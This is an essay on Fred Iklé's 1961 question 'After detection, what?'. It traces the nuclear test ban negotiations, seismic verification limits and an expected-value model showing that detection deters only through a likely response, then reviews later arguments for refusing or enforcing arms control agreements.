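# "After Detection, What?": The Argument That Verification Deters Only Through Response

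## Arms control verification in 1961 and the question Iklé raised

States sign arms control agreements to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, and each wants some assurance that the others are complying. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, using seismographs, aircraft, satellites or inspectors. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. A state that breaks the agreement is the violator, and a state whose security suffers from the breach is an injured party.

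In January 1961, Fred Charles Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institution, asked in the journal *Foreign Affairs* what happens once an injured party knows of a violation. He put the question roughly as "After detection, what?" American, British and Soviet diplomats in Geneva had by then spent more than two years trying to agree on a ban on nuclear tests, and they had argued mostly about the chance of catching a cheat. Later writers asked Iklé's question about Iraq and North Korea, and it now arises for proposed agreements on artificial intelligence.

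### The test ban talks

Radioactive fallout led to demands for a nuclear test ban. In 1954, debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died and several others fell seriously ill. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty), describe the dispute that followed over whether the ban or the controls should come first. Moscow wanted states to stop testing first and set up controls later, because it expected inspectors to spy. Washington wanted the controls first, because it feared that a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead.

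Testing went underground in September 1957, when the United States set off RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) so deep under Nevada that the rock held in all the radioactive debris. Observers can detect a test in the atmosphere from sound waves, radio signals and air samples. From a distance, they can detect a contained underground test only from its seismic waves, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as RAINIER's.

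Scientists from both blocs met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how instruments might tell an explosion from an earthquake. RAINIER was the only underground nuclear explosion they had data from. The one criterion they accepted was "first motion". An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every distant station should register an initial upward jolt, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at at least some stations. The method needs clear readings from several well-placed stations, so the size of the network limits how small a test it can identify. American advisers calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British design with 160 to 170 land posts, meant to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons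 and up. It also mattered who ran the posts, because anyone could make an upward jolt look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

The network could not identify every event. The experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to look just like five-kiloton explosions, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* converted to two to eight suspected breaches a month. Inspectors would have to visit the sites. According to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference, which the CIA released in 1993, the delegates reasoned that inspecting the unidentified events and a random selection of smaller ones would discourage violations because no violator could feel safe from exposure. They were treating exposure itself as what a violator fears.

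Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, alongside a moratorium on testing. By January the Americans were taking back part of what the experts had agreed. Data from HARDTACK II, a new series of underground tests in Nevada, suggested that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as previously thought would resemble an explosion of a given size. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 100 to 500 ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China alone. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to get round it.

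Much of the American pessimism turned out to be wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could pass for a five-kiloton explosion at about zero a year. Part of the error lay in the relation between seismic magnitude *m* and explosive yield *Y* in kilotons. Romney apparently used

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

which makes a magnitude of 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. In February 1960 the United States proposed that magnitude as the threshold for a ban on underground tests. Later measurements brought the equivalent yield down to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 kilotons at what became the main Soviet test site, so the proposed ban would have constrained Soviet testing a good deal more than either side supposed.

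By early 1961 the two sides were also stuck on how many times a year inspectors could enter the Soviet Union. Washington wanted to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified events. It took this to mean twenty visits a year, which it considered enough to deter cheating. Moscow held that the number was a political matter and offered three. A simple calculation shows why the gap seemed important. Twenty visits at 30 percent implies about 67 unidentified events a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and always found evidence of a test where there had been one, a single hidden test would run a 30 percent risk of discovery under the American quota and a 4.5 percent risk under the Soviet one. For a series of five tests, the risk of at least one discovery would be about 83 and 21 percent respectively. These figures are rough, because real inspectors would choose better than at random but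 would sometimes miss the evidence.

The two sides' proposed inspection quotas moved closer but never met. The United States, which had asked for twenty, came down to between eight and ten. Soviet diplomats took the cut as proof that the old figure had been baseless, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Washington then offered seven, while its delegate to the ENDC, the eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that took up the talks in 1962, still spoke of the need to maximize the deterrent effect of inspections. Moscow stayed at two or three. The 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call it the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

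### One hidden test, four steps

If the ban were in force and a signatory fired a five-kiloton device in a deep tunnel, in a region where earthquakes are common, four things would have to happen before the violator suffered any consequences.

The first is monitoring. Control posts record a tremor, but the signal is weak at several of them and the direction of first motion is unclear, so the monitors cannot yet tell whether a violation caused it.

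Someone must then judge compliance. In Geneva the West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. According to Scoville, an inspection team looks for recently used mine shafts, excavations and traces of instruments, and may have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample before it can prove anything. GNOME, a three-kiloton American explosion about 350 meters underground in New Mexico in December 1961, showed how this step could go wrong. Seismologists working only from the signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometers. Their estimate of its location was also far enough off that the actual site fell outside the 200 square kilometers that a Soviet proposal would have opened to inspectors. That proposal also ruled out inspecting anything deeper than 60 kilometers,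 so under its terms GNOME would have passed for an earthquake.

If the drill brings up radioactive debris and proves a violation, the injured country's government still has to decide how to respond. It might protest, press for sanctions, resume its own tests or leave the treaty, and each course will have opponents at home and among allies. A better seismograph helps at this point only to the extent that it makes the evidence harder to dispute.

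Last, the government has to carry out the response, which can take preparations it has not made. The end of the moratorium is an example, though a moratorium is not a treaty. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so at once, so there was nothing to detect. Richards and Zavales report that the United States was ill-prepared. Its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, because the purchase might have signaled an intention to break out. The United States managed a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. It is hard to say how much of that delay was by choice and how much was due to unreadiness.

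The negotiators at Geneva focused mostly on monitoring and the rules for judging compliance, but they gave some attention to how to respond to violations. When the Soviet Union proposed a short draft treaty in late 1958, one Western objection was that it did not provide for sanctions against violators.

### What others wrote about enforcement

Someone who wanted to read about responses in 1960 would not have found much. Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was an attempt to supply a handbook for the whole field. Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the President, wrote in the foreword that the literature was missing because nobody had anything to publish, and that secrecy was not to blame. Of the issue's twenty essays, one has enforcement in its title. (Titles are thin evidence of what is inside, of course.)

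That essay is by Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard. Sohn argues that adversaries, unlike friends, cannot rely on each other's word, so they need to agree in advance on how to resolve disputes and secure compliance. He spends much of the essay designing courts. One version has eight regional courts of three judges each, none of them native to the region, under an appeals tribunal with three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges. Sohn also describes a hypothetical dispute in which the managers of a nuclear power plant turn inspectors away, and an international disarmament organization asks the government to let them in. The government answers that the treaty does not cover the plant, or that the inspectors have used up their annual quota. If negotiation fails, the organization takes the matter to the tribunal.

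This is careful work on how to judge compliance among parties who distrust each other. It would help most when a state disputes its obligations. A state that has dug a tunnel to test in secret already knows its obligations and may well ignore the ruling, in which case the injured party still has to decide what to do.

### Iklé's memorandum and article

The contributors to *Daedalus* met for two days in May 1960 to go over their drafts, and the editor names Iklé among the participants whose comments proved valuable. That same year, RAND issued his research memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (Iklé, 1960). Its abstract lists four consequences that a detected violator might face: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and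 measures that go further.

*After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961) followed in January 1961. It was only thirteen pages long, and in *Foreign Affairs* it reached a far wider public than a RAND working paper could. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that the article's examples come almost entirely from the proposed test ban. He adds that people tend to remember the question as rhetorical, with "nothing" as the implied answer, although Iklé went on to describe and assess several things that states could do.

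Iklé held no arms control office when he wrote the article, and the treaty it discussed did not yet exist. The Kennedy administration created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency only in September 1961, as Richards and Zavales note, and William Foster was directing it by January 1963. Iklé ran the agency in the 1970s, under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and later served as under secretary of defense for policy under Reagan. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011), calls him a thoughtful skeptic of arms control, which seems fair to his later career.

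### "Not enough" and "worthless"

Later writers took one sentence from the article, which Roberts quotes as "detecting violations is not enough." A common paraphrase makes the stronger, and importantly different, claim that detection is worthless without political will.

The dispute over 650 stations or 170, and over twenty inspections or three, was about the chance of detecting a violation. Iklé argued that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that expects an effective response to be unlikely. Detection is still necessary, because nobody can respond to a violation that nobody has noticed, and Iklé wanted parties to an agreement to know that they could both detect a violation and respond to it.

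The stronger claim also requires that *r* fall to nearly zero whenever political will is lacking, and that detection have no use except to deter. The second premise looks doubtful, since a state that monitors a treaty and finds no violations learns that it can safely keep complying. Allan Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the gap between technical capability and political will had grown very wide, because technical problems stay solved while political progress can reverse almost overnight. His judgment is a reason to worry about *r*, but it doesn't show that *p* is worthless.

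Iklé assumed that a violation would probably be detected and asked what reaction a potential violator would have to expect, and from whom, to conclude that cheating was not worthwhile.

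## Iklé's argument that detection deters only through its consequences

A government considering breaking an arms control agreement will compare how it expects to fare if it cheats with how it would fare if it complies. Discovery alone does little to change that comparison. If a state tests a warhead in a deep tunnel, its designers keep the data even if a foreign seismologist identifies the explosion. Whether the test was worth it depends on how other governments respond, and the state will have considered that before testing.

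Iklé concluded that planners, who had long studied how an opponent might avoid detection, also needed to study how it might escape the penalty after being found out. The steps of his argument below follow Roberts, who quotes and paraphrases the 1961 article with page references.

The four consequences in Iklé's 1960 memorandum range roughly from the least burdensome for the injured party, world opinion, to the most burdensome, military measures that do more than restore the balance.

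### World opinion

A government caught cheating has to face the reaction of the press, neutral states and its own allies. Relying on that reaction is appealing largely because it requires almost nothing of the injured party. Iklé doubted that anyone could quickly turn the reaction into political or military changes that would hurt the violator. In a sentence that Roberts quotes, he wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short."

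The timing favors the violator because data from a secret test stay useful for as long as the state builds warheads, while the protests may last a few months. To deter a violation, the protests would have to be very damaging at their height or lead to something that lasts longer, such as the loss of an ally.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing at the start of September 1961, soon after Iklé's article came out, and the United States followed later that month. These decisions were a partial test of whether world opinion works as a penalty. In March 1962, *The Outlook at Geneva*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that they had destroyed that assumption and called world opinion "just a nuisance." The episode is weaker evidence than the Crimson article suggested, because neither government had broken a treaty, Moscow announced what it was doing, and Washington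 could point to the Soviet tests as its reason.

In 2021 General David Berger, then commandant of the US Marine Corps, proposed a more recent version of the idea that exposure deters, which he called "deterrence by detection." He thought threats of punishment had often failed. Three aircraft carriers in the East China Sea, he said, would not stop China's coast guard or maritime militia from scaring away a fishing fleet. He wanted to convince adversaries that the United States would see whatever they did and publicize it widely.

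In *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, Trachtenberg (2026) calls this a fallacy. He is skeptical of arms control in general, and first published the essay in 2023. His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which went ahead even though the United States had released satellite photographs and an unprecedented amount of declassified intelligence about the troops on the border. So exposure can fail to deter a government that badly wants something. The invasion is weaker evidence against Berger's own example, the harassment of a fishing fleet, where there is much less to gain and a modest embarrassment might be enough.

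The evidence for exposure is not strong either. Its defenders cite November 2022, when publicly released American intelligence suggested that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack came. But it is hard to know whether Iran would have attacked otherwise, and the defenders admit that the method offers no guarantee.

Trachtenberg accepts that sharing intelligence helps allies stay united after an act of aggression, but he thinks this is not enough to deter one beforehand. The two effects are harder to separate than he suggests. If a violator can foresee that published evidence will hold a coalition together, it will expect a harsher response, and that expectation may deter it. Exposure would then work by making the other consequences more likely, which is compatible with Iklé's argument.

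### Political and economic reactions

The injured country can break off talks, cut trade or press its allies to join sanctions. Iklé thought such measures could be useful, but expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. This is a serious limitation, since adventurous governments are presumably more likely to cheat.

Iklé also expected governments to have trouble maintaining sanctions, because an injured party usually has other business with the violator. When the injured party gets proof of a violation, it may be in the middle of negotiating a border, hoping for a trade agreement, or trying to keep an alliance together. It might not want to risk what he called "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion."

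The word "accomplished" is important because sanctions cannot undo a test that has already taken place. Before a violation, threatening sanctions is easy, and if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Afterward, sanctions can only make the next violation less attractive, and that benefit is distant and uncertain. Officials who have to weigh it against an agreement they spent two years negotiating may well choose the agreement without being weak or foolish, and a potential violator can predict their choice.

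Iklé thought that international organizations could play an influential role in sustaining the will to punish, though he also saw that a violator could exploit their weaknesses. An obvious weakness would have been the veto that the Soviet Union wanted in the test ban's control commission.

Responding to a violation can also be harder when a treaty has many parties. Roberts observes that a breach of a multilateral treaty may threaten only a few of its members. When he wrote in 2001, for instance, Middle Eastern parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states little interest in restoring Iraq's. A state that isn't endangered by a violation has less reason to give up trade to punish the violator.

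Iklé concluded that political and economic sanctions were unlikely to be viable without military measures to go with them.

### Restorative measures

Iklé distinguished military measures by how far they go. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. For example, it resumes its own warhead tests if the violator has tested a warhead, or builds more missiles if the violator has built extra ones.

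This seems proportionate, and a government could easily defend it at home and abroad. Iklé thought it had limited value as a deterrent, and he summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." The violator gets ahead if nobody detects the violation. If somebody does, the injured party catches up and both sides are where they would have been with no treaty, so the violator doesn't fall behind in either case. The injured party may also detect the violation and fail to respond, which leaves the violator ahead even though everyone knows what it did.

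"Even" may be optimistic for the injured party. A country that let its laboratories run down while it kept to the agreement cannot immediately regain the position it would have had, as the Americans found in 1961. In other cases, the country would not want to regain its old position. The United States gave up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and Roberts points out that it would not rebuild that arsenal in response to Russian violations of the treaty banning such weapons. It would have to restore the military balance in another way, such as by improving its defenses against biological attack.

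However, cheating is not always as good a bet for the violator as Iklé's phrase suggests, because "even" means even without a treaty. A state that signed because it preferred mutual restraint to an arms race would then be worse off than if it had complied, so for that state losing the treaty is itself a penalty. How well restoration deters therefore depends on how much the potential violator values the agreement. Iklé's phrase best fits a state that signed reluctantly or meant to cheat from the start. Verification matters most for such states, so his worry still holds, but it does not apply equally to every party.

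### Punitive measures and the "double sacrifice"

Punitive measures go beyond restoration and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé was thinking mainly of rearmament. Roberts notes that the superpowers were already approaching mutual assured destruction, in which each could destroy the other no matter who struck first, and that this ruled out punishing a violator by force.

Rearmament could work as a punishment because a violation gives the injured party good reason to assume that its adversary has aggressive intentions, and Iklé argued that it should assume so. Before the violation, it may have been unsure whether the adversary was peaceful. Now it gives up on negotiated restraint and spends more on its forces to deter an attack that it takes more seriously. A violator that wanted a small lead in warhead design may instead face a rival that arms faster than it would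 have if the two had never signed an agreement. The violator therefore has to consider that its military position could be worse in the long run, whatever it gained at first.

Responding to a violation hurts the injured party too. Iklé wrote that those who want to prevent violations must show an "evident determination to make a double sacrifice." They must be ready to carry a heavier economic burden for defense and to accept the risk of more intense military competition. Countries often sign arms control agreements to avoid these two things, so to protect the agreement, the injured party must be willing to give up much of what it hoped to get from it. The determination must be evident because it cannot deter a potential violator that does not know about it.

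The threat can only deter a violator that expects to do badly in the competition. In 1961 the United States had the larger economy and could plausibly threaten to outspend the Soviet Union. If a small country threatened to outbuild a much larger neighbor, carrying out the threat would mostly hurt the small country.

Iklé also expected domestic opposition, with doves resisting any military measures because they would increase the risk of nuclear war. The response that would hurt the violator most would therefore be especially hard for a government to carry out. A potential violator might reasonably worry more about a credible moderate response than about a severe one it doesn't believe will happen.

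### How a violator can escape the penalty

The violator can also act to protect itself from the response. Iklé wrote that the likelihood of detection will not deter a nation that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction." He thought the injured party should study these possibilities in advance, just as it studies ways a violator could hide a test.

A violator can discourage a reaction by keeping the injured country from deciding on one. After a secret test, it might insist that the tremor was an earthquake, threaten to leave other negotiations, or offer a concession that the injured country's allies would be sorry to lose. It does not have to convince everyone if it can keep the argument going until officials and newspapers move on.

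A violator circumvents a reaction when the injured party acts but its measures do not have the intended effect. The violator might buy embargoed goods through a third country or move the banned work to a site the new measures do not cover. If it has a veto in an international commission, it can block the collective response and leave the injured party to act alone.

A government absorbs a reaction when it suffers the penalty and continues the violation. It may do this because it values the new weapon more than the trade it loses, or because the leaders who ordered the violation don't bear the hardship themselves.

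Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, use nearly the same list when they ask what a violator could do to "inhibit, fend off, or withstand a response." They conclude that the Soviet Union built an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk despite the likelihood of detection because it expected the response to be acceptable.

A harsher penalty might deter a government that expects to absorb a mild one, but it will do little against a government that expects to talk its way out of any penalty.

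### A model of the argument

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument more precise. The model here is a reconstruction, and neither the symbols nor the numbers are Iklé's.

Let *p* be the chance that someone detects a violation, and *r* the chance that a detected violation meets an effective response. The violator faces a response with probability *p·r*. Let *G* be what it gains from a violation that goes unanswered, and *L* what it loses, compared with complying, from one that is answered. If complying is worth zero, then the expected value of cheating is

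(1 − *p·r*)·*G* − *p·r·L* = *G* − *p·r*·(*G* + *L*).

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means that

*p·r* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that *G* = 10 and *L* = 20. The threshold is then 10/30, or one third.

| Detection *p* | Response *r* | *p·r* | Expected value of cheating | Does the treaty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | +4.3 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −2.0 | Yes |
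| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 | +4.0 | No |

The treaty with excellent monitoring fails to deter violations because a response is doubtful, while the one that misses half of all violations succeeds because those detected usually draw a response. If the probability of a response, *r*, is 0.2, no detection rate is high enough, because even perfect monitoring leaves *p·r* at 0.2.

*L* is how much worse off the violator is after the response than it would have been under compliance, so it is negative if the violator still comes out ahead. Suppose that public condemnation does the violator 6 units of harm but leaves its gain of 10 intact. The violator is still 4 ahead, so *L* is −4 and the threshold is 10/6. Since no probability can exceed 1, condemnation would fail to deter even if it were certain. Iklé's doubts about world opinion fit this case well, though he also doubted that world opinion would have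 much effect at all.

With restoration only, *L* = 0 and the threshold is 1, so the violator gains on average from cheating whenever *p·r* is below 1. This is the "heads you lose, tails we're even" case. Even with *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, the violator's expected gain is 1.45. But suppose the violator also values the treaty and would be worse off by 5 without it. Then *L* = 5, the threshold falls to two thirds, and the same *p* and *r* are enough to deter cheating.

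Punitive measures make *L* larger and so lower the threshold. If they also make a response less likely, though, a government can choose a punishment too severe to deter. Take *p* = 0.95 and *G* = 10 again. Suppose the injured party would carry out restoration with probability 0.9, a moderate punishment (*L* = 10) with probability 0.6, and a severe one (*L* = 20) with probability 0.2. Restoration and the severe punishment both fail to deter, as the earlier figures show. The moderate punishment does deter, because *p·r* is 0.57 and the threshold is 0.5. These probabilities are invented, and a government more willing to punish would get a different answer, but they show why Iklé's argument does not imply that governments should punish more harshly.

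### What better detection is worth

We can also use the model to check the popular version of Iklé's claim, that detection is worthless without political will. Raising *p* lowers the expected value of cheating by *r*·(*G* + *L*) for each unit of *p*. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers that value by 10.8 when *r* is 0.8 and by 2.7 when *r* is 0.2. Better detection therefore has some deterrent value as long as *r* is above zero and the response harms the violator.

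Better monitoring deters some moderately tempted states, even though it fails to deter the one in the table. That state would gain 10, so cheating still pays after better monitoring takes 2.7 off its expected payoff. But a treaty may have many parties, and the same party may be more tempted in some years than in others. With *L* at 20 and *r* at 0.2, raising detection from 0.5 to 0.95 means the treaty deters states with gains up to about 4.7, instead of about 2.2.

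Similarly, a more reliable response lowers the value of cheating by *p*·(*G* + *L*) for each unit of *r*. This is more than better detection does when detection is already good and responses are doubtful. At *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.2, perfect detection would lower the value of cheating by only another 0.3, while raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower it by 2.85. The comparison leaves out how hard each improvement is to achieve, and it may be easier to buy seismographs than to change how a government makes decisions.

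### The assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that *p* and *r* are independent, but a change in one will often affect the other. Multiplying them is still valid, because *r* is defined as the chance of a response to a violation that has already been detected. Better instruments may produce clearer evidence, which makes a response more likely. They may also pick up more faint and disputable signals on which no government would act. If monitors raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 entirely by adding signals of this kind, *r* falls from 0.8 to about 0.42. The product stays at 0.40, so the better instruments add no deterrence.

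In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), Lippitz and Strait, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether short-notice inspections of suspicious sites would deter Soviet cheating. Their model combines detection and response in a single probability, *x*. They assume, as Iklé did, that evidence matters little to the inspected state if it leads to no response. The two sides' decisions are hard to analyze separately, they explain, because the inspected state decides whether to cheat partly by estimating how likely the inspector is to respond, and the inspector decides whether to respond partly by estimating how likely the other state is to cheat. To make the problem manageable, they assume that the inspector fixes in advance how much evidence will trigger a response.

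They add something that the simpler model leaves out, the risk of accusing an innocent state. Let *y* be the chance that a state which complies faces no response. Lippitz and Strait rank the outcomes from the inspected state's point of view. Undetected cheating is best and gets a value of 1, and a false accusation is worst and gets 0. Accepted compliance, *V*₃, and cheating that meets a response, *V*₂, fall in between, with *V*₃ the higher. The state will comply as long as

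*x*·(1 − *V*₂) + *y·V*₃ > 1.

If the inspector never accuses anyone falsely, *y* is 1 and this reduces to the earlier condition, with *x* in place of *p·r*.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose again that *G* = 10 and *L* = 20, and that an innocent state also loses 20 if it is falsely accused. If a complying state has a 10 percent chance of being falsely accused, the threshold rises from one third to 0.40, and the treaty in the second row of the table only breaks even. At 20 percent, the threshold is about 0.47 and that treaty fails. An injured party therefore cannot keep improving deterrence by responding to weaker and weaker evidence. Lippitz and Strait similarly argue that the inspector makes many false accusations if the trigger is too low, and that many violations go unpunished if it is too high.

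In the extreme case, a state faces the same penalty whatever it does, so the penalty does not deter it at all. The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, made a similar argument in February 2022, when critics wanted sanctions on Russia before it had invaded Ukraine. As Trachtenberg recounts, Kirby said that if you punish somebody for something they haven't done yet, they might as well go ahead and do it. Holding sanctions in reserve did not stop the invasion either. Deterrence requires a penalty that depends on the violation, but the violator may still think that the penalty is too small or that it won't come.

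In the model, the violator also knows *p* and *r*. Real governments have to estimate both, and whether they are deterred depends on those estimates. An injured party that would respond firmly gets no deterrent benefit if the violator thinks it is bluffing, while a convincing bluff might deter for years. Lippitz and Strait mention that a state might commit a small evasion to test its adversary's monitoring and willingness to respond. Letting a small violation pass, even if it seems harmless, gives the violator a reason to lower its estimate of *r* before it tries something larger.

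Some governments also do not weigh risks by expected value. A cautious government may comply even when cheating would benefit it on average, because it fears the bad outcome, while an adventurous one may cheat at odds that everyone else would consider poor. This would help explain why Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments.

Finally, the model treats *G* as fixed, but monitoring can reduce it. A state that has to hide its tests may need to dig deeper, test smaller devices or test less often, and it learns less for the money it spends. Lippitz and Strait count this as a separate way that inspections can deter, since it lowers the value of cheating even if inspectors find nothing. In 1962, The Harvard Crimson similarly suggested a test ban that would make violations unprofitable by reducing their rewards instead of relying on penalties. In the first row of the table,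 monitoring that cut the gain from 10 to 4 would make a failing treaty succeed with no change in *r*.

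## Two conclusions from Iklé: refuse agreements or prepare responses

A government that doubts its own response to violations can refuse to sign an agreement, on the grounds that the other side will cheat and get away with it, or it can sign and prepare to respond, so that *r* is higher by the time anyone cheats. People have cited Iklé in support of both choices. Roberts found that opponents of arms control cited him to argue that agreements are possible only when nobody needs them, while supporters cited him to argue that governments should maintain agreements as carefully as they negotiate them.

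Both groups accept that detection alone will not deter. They disagree about whether a democracy can make itself respond.

### Why a democracy might protect the agreement

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who sat on the intelligence committee, published "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" in *Strategic Review* in the summer of 1983. That October William Clark, the national security adviser, sent President Reagan the article as "important conceptual background." Clark's memo and the article are in the White House folder *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

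Wallop starts with a quarrel between two other senators over SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States had signed but not ratified. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. James McClure accused the Soviet Union of testing two, and Joseph Biden said he was wrong. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in size or weight, but nobody could call the difference a violation until the twelfth test, and the Soviets had held three. However, the load the second missile could carry differed by more than 200 percent from that of any similar Soviet missile. Wallop said that Biden was right about the law and McClure about the substance, but that both had missed what mattered, which was that Moscow was producing new missiles much faster than Washington.

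Iklé thought the trouble began before any violation. Governments normally judge a partner's intentions before negotiating, but in arms control they tend to treat the agreement itself as a sign of good intentions. An accusation of cheating then threatens the whole policy.

Wallop restated Iklé's article as a set of habits among democratic politicians. Leaders with evidence of a violation may doubt that it will convince the public unless the violator confesses, and they may have staked their reputations on the agreement. If they announce the violation, they must also propose a remedy, which will probably cost more and frighten voters more than carrying on as before. Iklé's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. During talks, it never seems a good time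 to accuse the other side, and as the violator's arsenal grows, its rivals want an accommodation with it even more. Each ally can also take the others' silence as a reason to say nothing.

This would explain why *r* might stay low even when the evidence is good and the injured party is able to respond. It would also make promises at the signing ceremony unreliable. Leaders declare that certain acts would make them withdraw, but Wallop says these declarations "become dead letters."

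Wallop was too quick, though, to attribute doubts about a violation to timidity. McClure had charged that at least fifteen Soviet underground tests since 1976 had broken a 150-kiloton limit. Wallop complained that American geophysicists had lobbied for a more lenient way of estimating yields because the old one produced unwelcome results. Later yield measurements from the main Soviet test site broadly supported the geophysicists. Some apparent reluctance to enforce a treaty may be sound judgment about weak evidence, and anyone counting failures to respond has to separate the two.

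Wallop wanted Washington to judge Soviet weapons by the threat they posed, whether or not a treaty allowed them. He did not ask for better enforcement. When a State Department official said the United States must "do a better job" of arms control, Wallop doubted that any formula would make Moscow give up what it had gained.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body for discussing, among other things, compliance with that year's agreements on missile defenses and strategic weapons. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, called it in 1985 "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept." Roberts cites the line as evidence that having a compliance mechanism does not guarantee that it works. Michael Krepon had quoted it in an August 1986 *Washington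 Post* article titled "How Reagan is Killing a Quiet Forum." The title makes the opposite claim, that the administration was ruining a useful body.

Both could be partly right, because the value of such a commission depends on the kind of dispute it gets. Private talks can clear up a misreading of the treaty, and they let a government drop a doubtful practice without a public confession. But they cannot punish anyone, and against a deliberate violator they may even lower *r*, because Iklé had warned that endless discussion could discourage a reaction. Someone who thought most Soviet violations were deliberate would therefore see the meetings as a cover-up, while others saw them as a patient effort to resolve problems.

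### Gray's arms control paradox

Colin Gray, a strategist with an unusually large following in the Pentagon, made the most general case for refusing agreements. In *House of Cards*, Gray (1992) argued that arms control has never worked because it cannot work. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute by his colleague Payne (2020), says that few scholars have affected American policy so directly.

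Gray's explanation was what he called the arms control paradox. States need arms control when they are hostile enough to fear each other's weapons, but the same hostility makes each want an advantage more than it wants to cooperate. They can therefore agree only to limits that don't seriously restrict their rivalry, on things neither side badly wanted. In a passage that Koch and colleagues quote, Gray wrote that any serious system of arms control is "achievable only between states who do not need them." His evidence came from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the talks on strategic nuclear weapons that began in 1969. He argued that in both periods the success of negotiations reflected the state of political relations and did not improve it.

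Gray went further than Iklé, who thought a credible threat might in principle make a hostile state keep its agreements. If Gray was right, preparing a response is mostly wasted effort, because the states that need deterring will not accept limits that matter to them.

However, two hostile governments can share an interest in avoiding a particular danger. The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Gray answered such cases by arguing that arms control is either impossible or unimportant, and a treaty that allowed underground testing could count as unimportant. But a critic can say this about almost any treaty that rivals sign. To test the paradox, someone would have to say beforehand which limits would count as important.

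Hostility also affects both sides of Iklé's calculation, making cheating more tempting and giving the injured party a stronger reason to respond. Gray's conclusion is best supported where hostility increases the temptation but not the response, as Wallop thought happens in democracies.

### The recent case for refusal

The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that Payne co-founded, has restated these arguments now that the United States faces both Russia and China. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology*, moderated a symposium in September 2025. He said that arms control agreements had not brought the joys of stability and predictability, so Americans should thank them for their service "and send them on their way," a rule he borrowed from the tidying expert Marie Kondo. His reasoning was close to Gray's, in that he believed no treaty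 could reconcile the goals of Russia and China, which want to overturn the existing order, with those of the United States, which wants to preserve it.

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the same institute, makes the longer case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), which adds institutional reasons to Wallop's political ones. To win the Senate's consent, an administration plays down the chance of cheating and the difficulty of enforcing the treaty. Senators rarely press it on what it would do about a violation, partly because it could not commit its successors. Once the treaty is in force, officials who helped negotiate it are reluctant to announce that it has failed.

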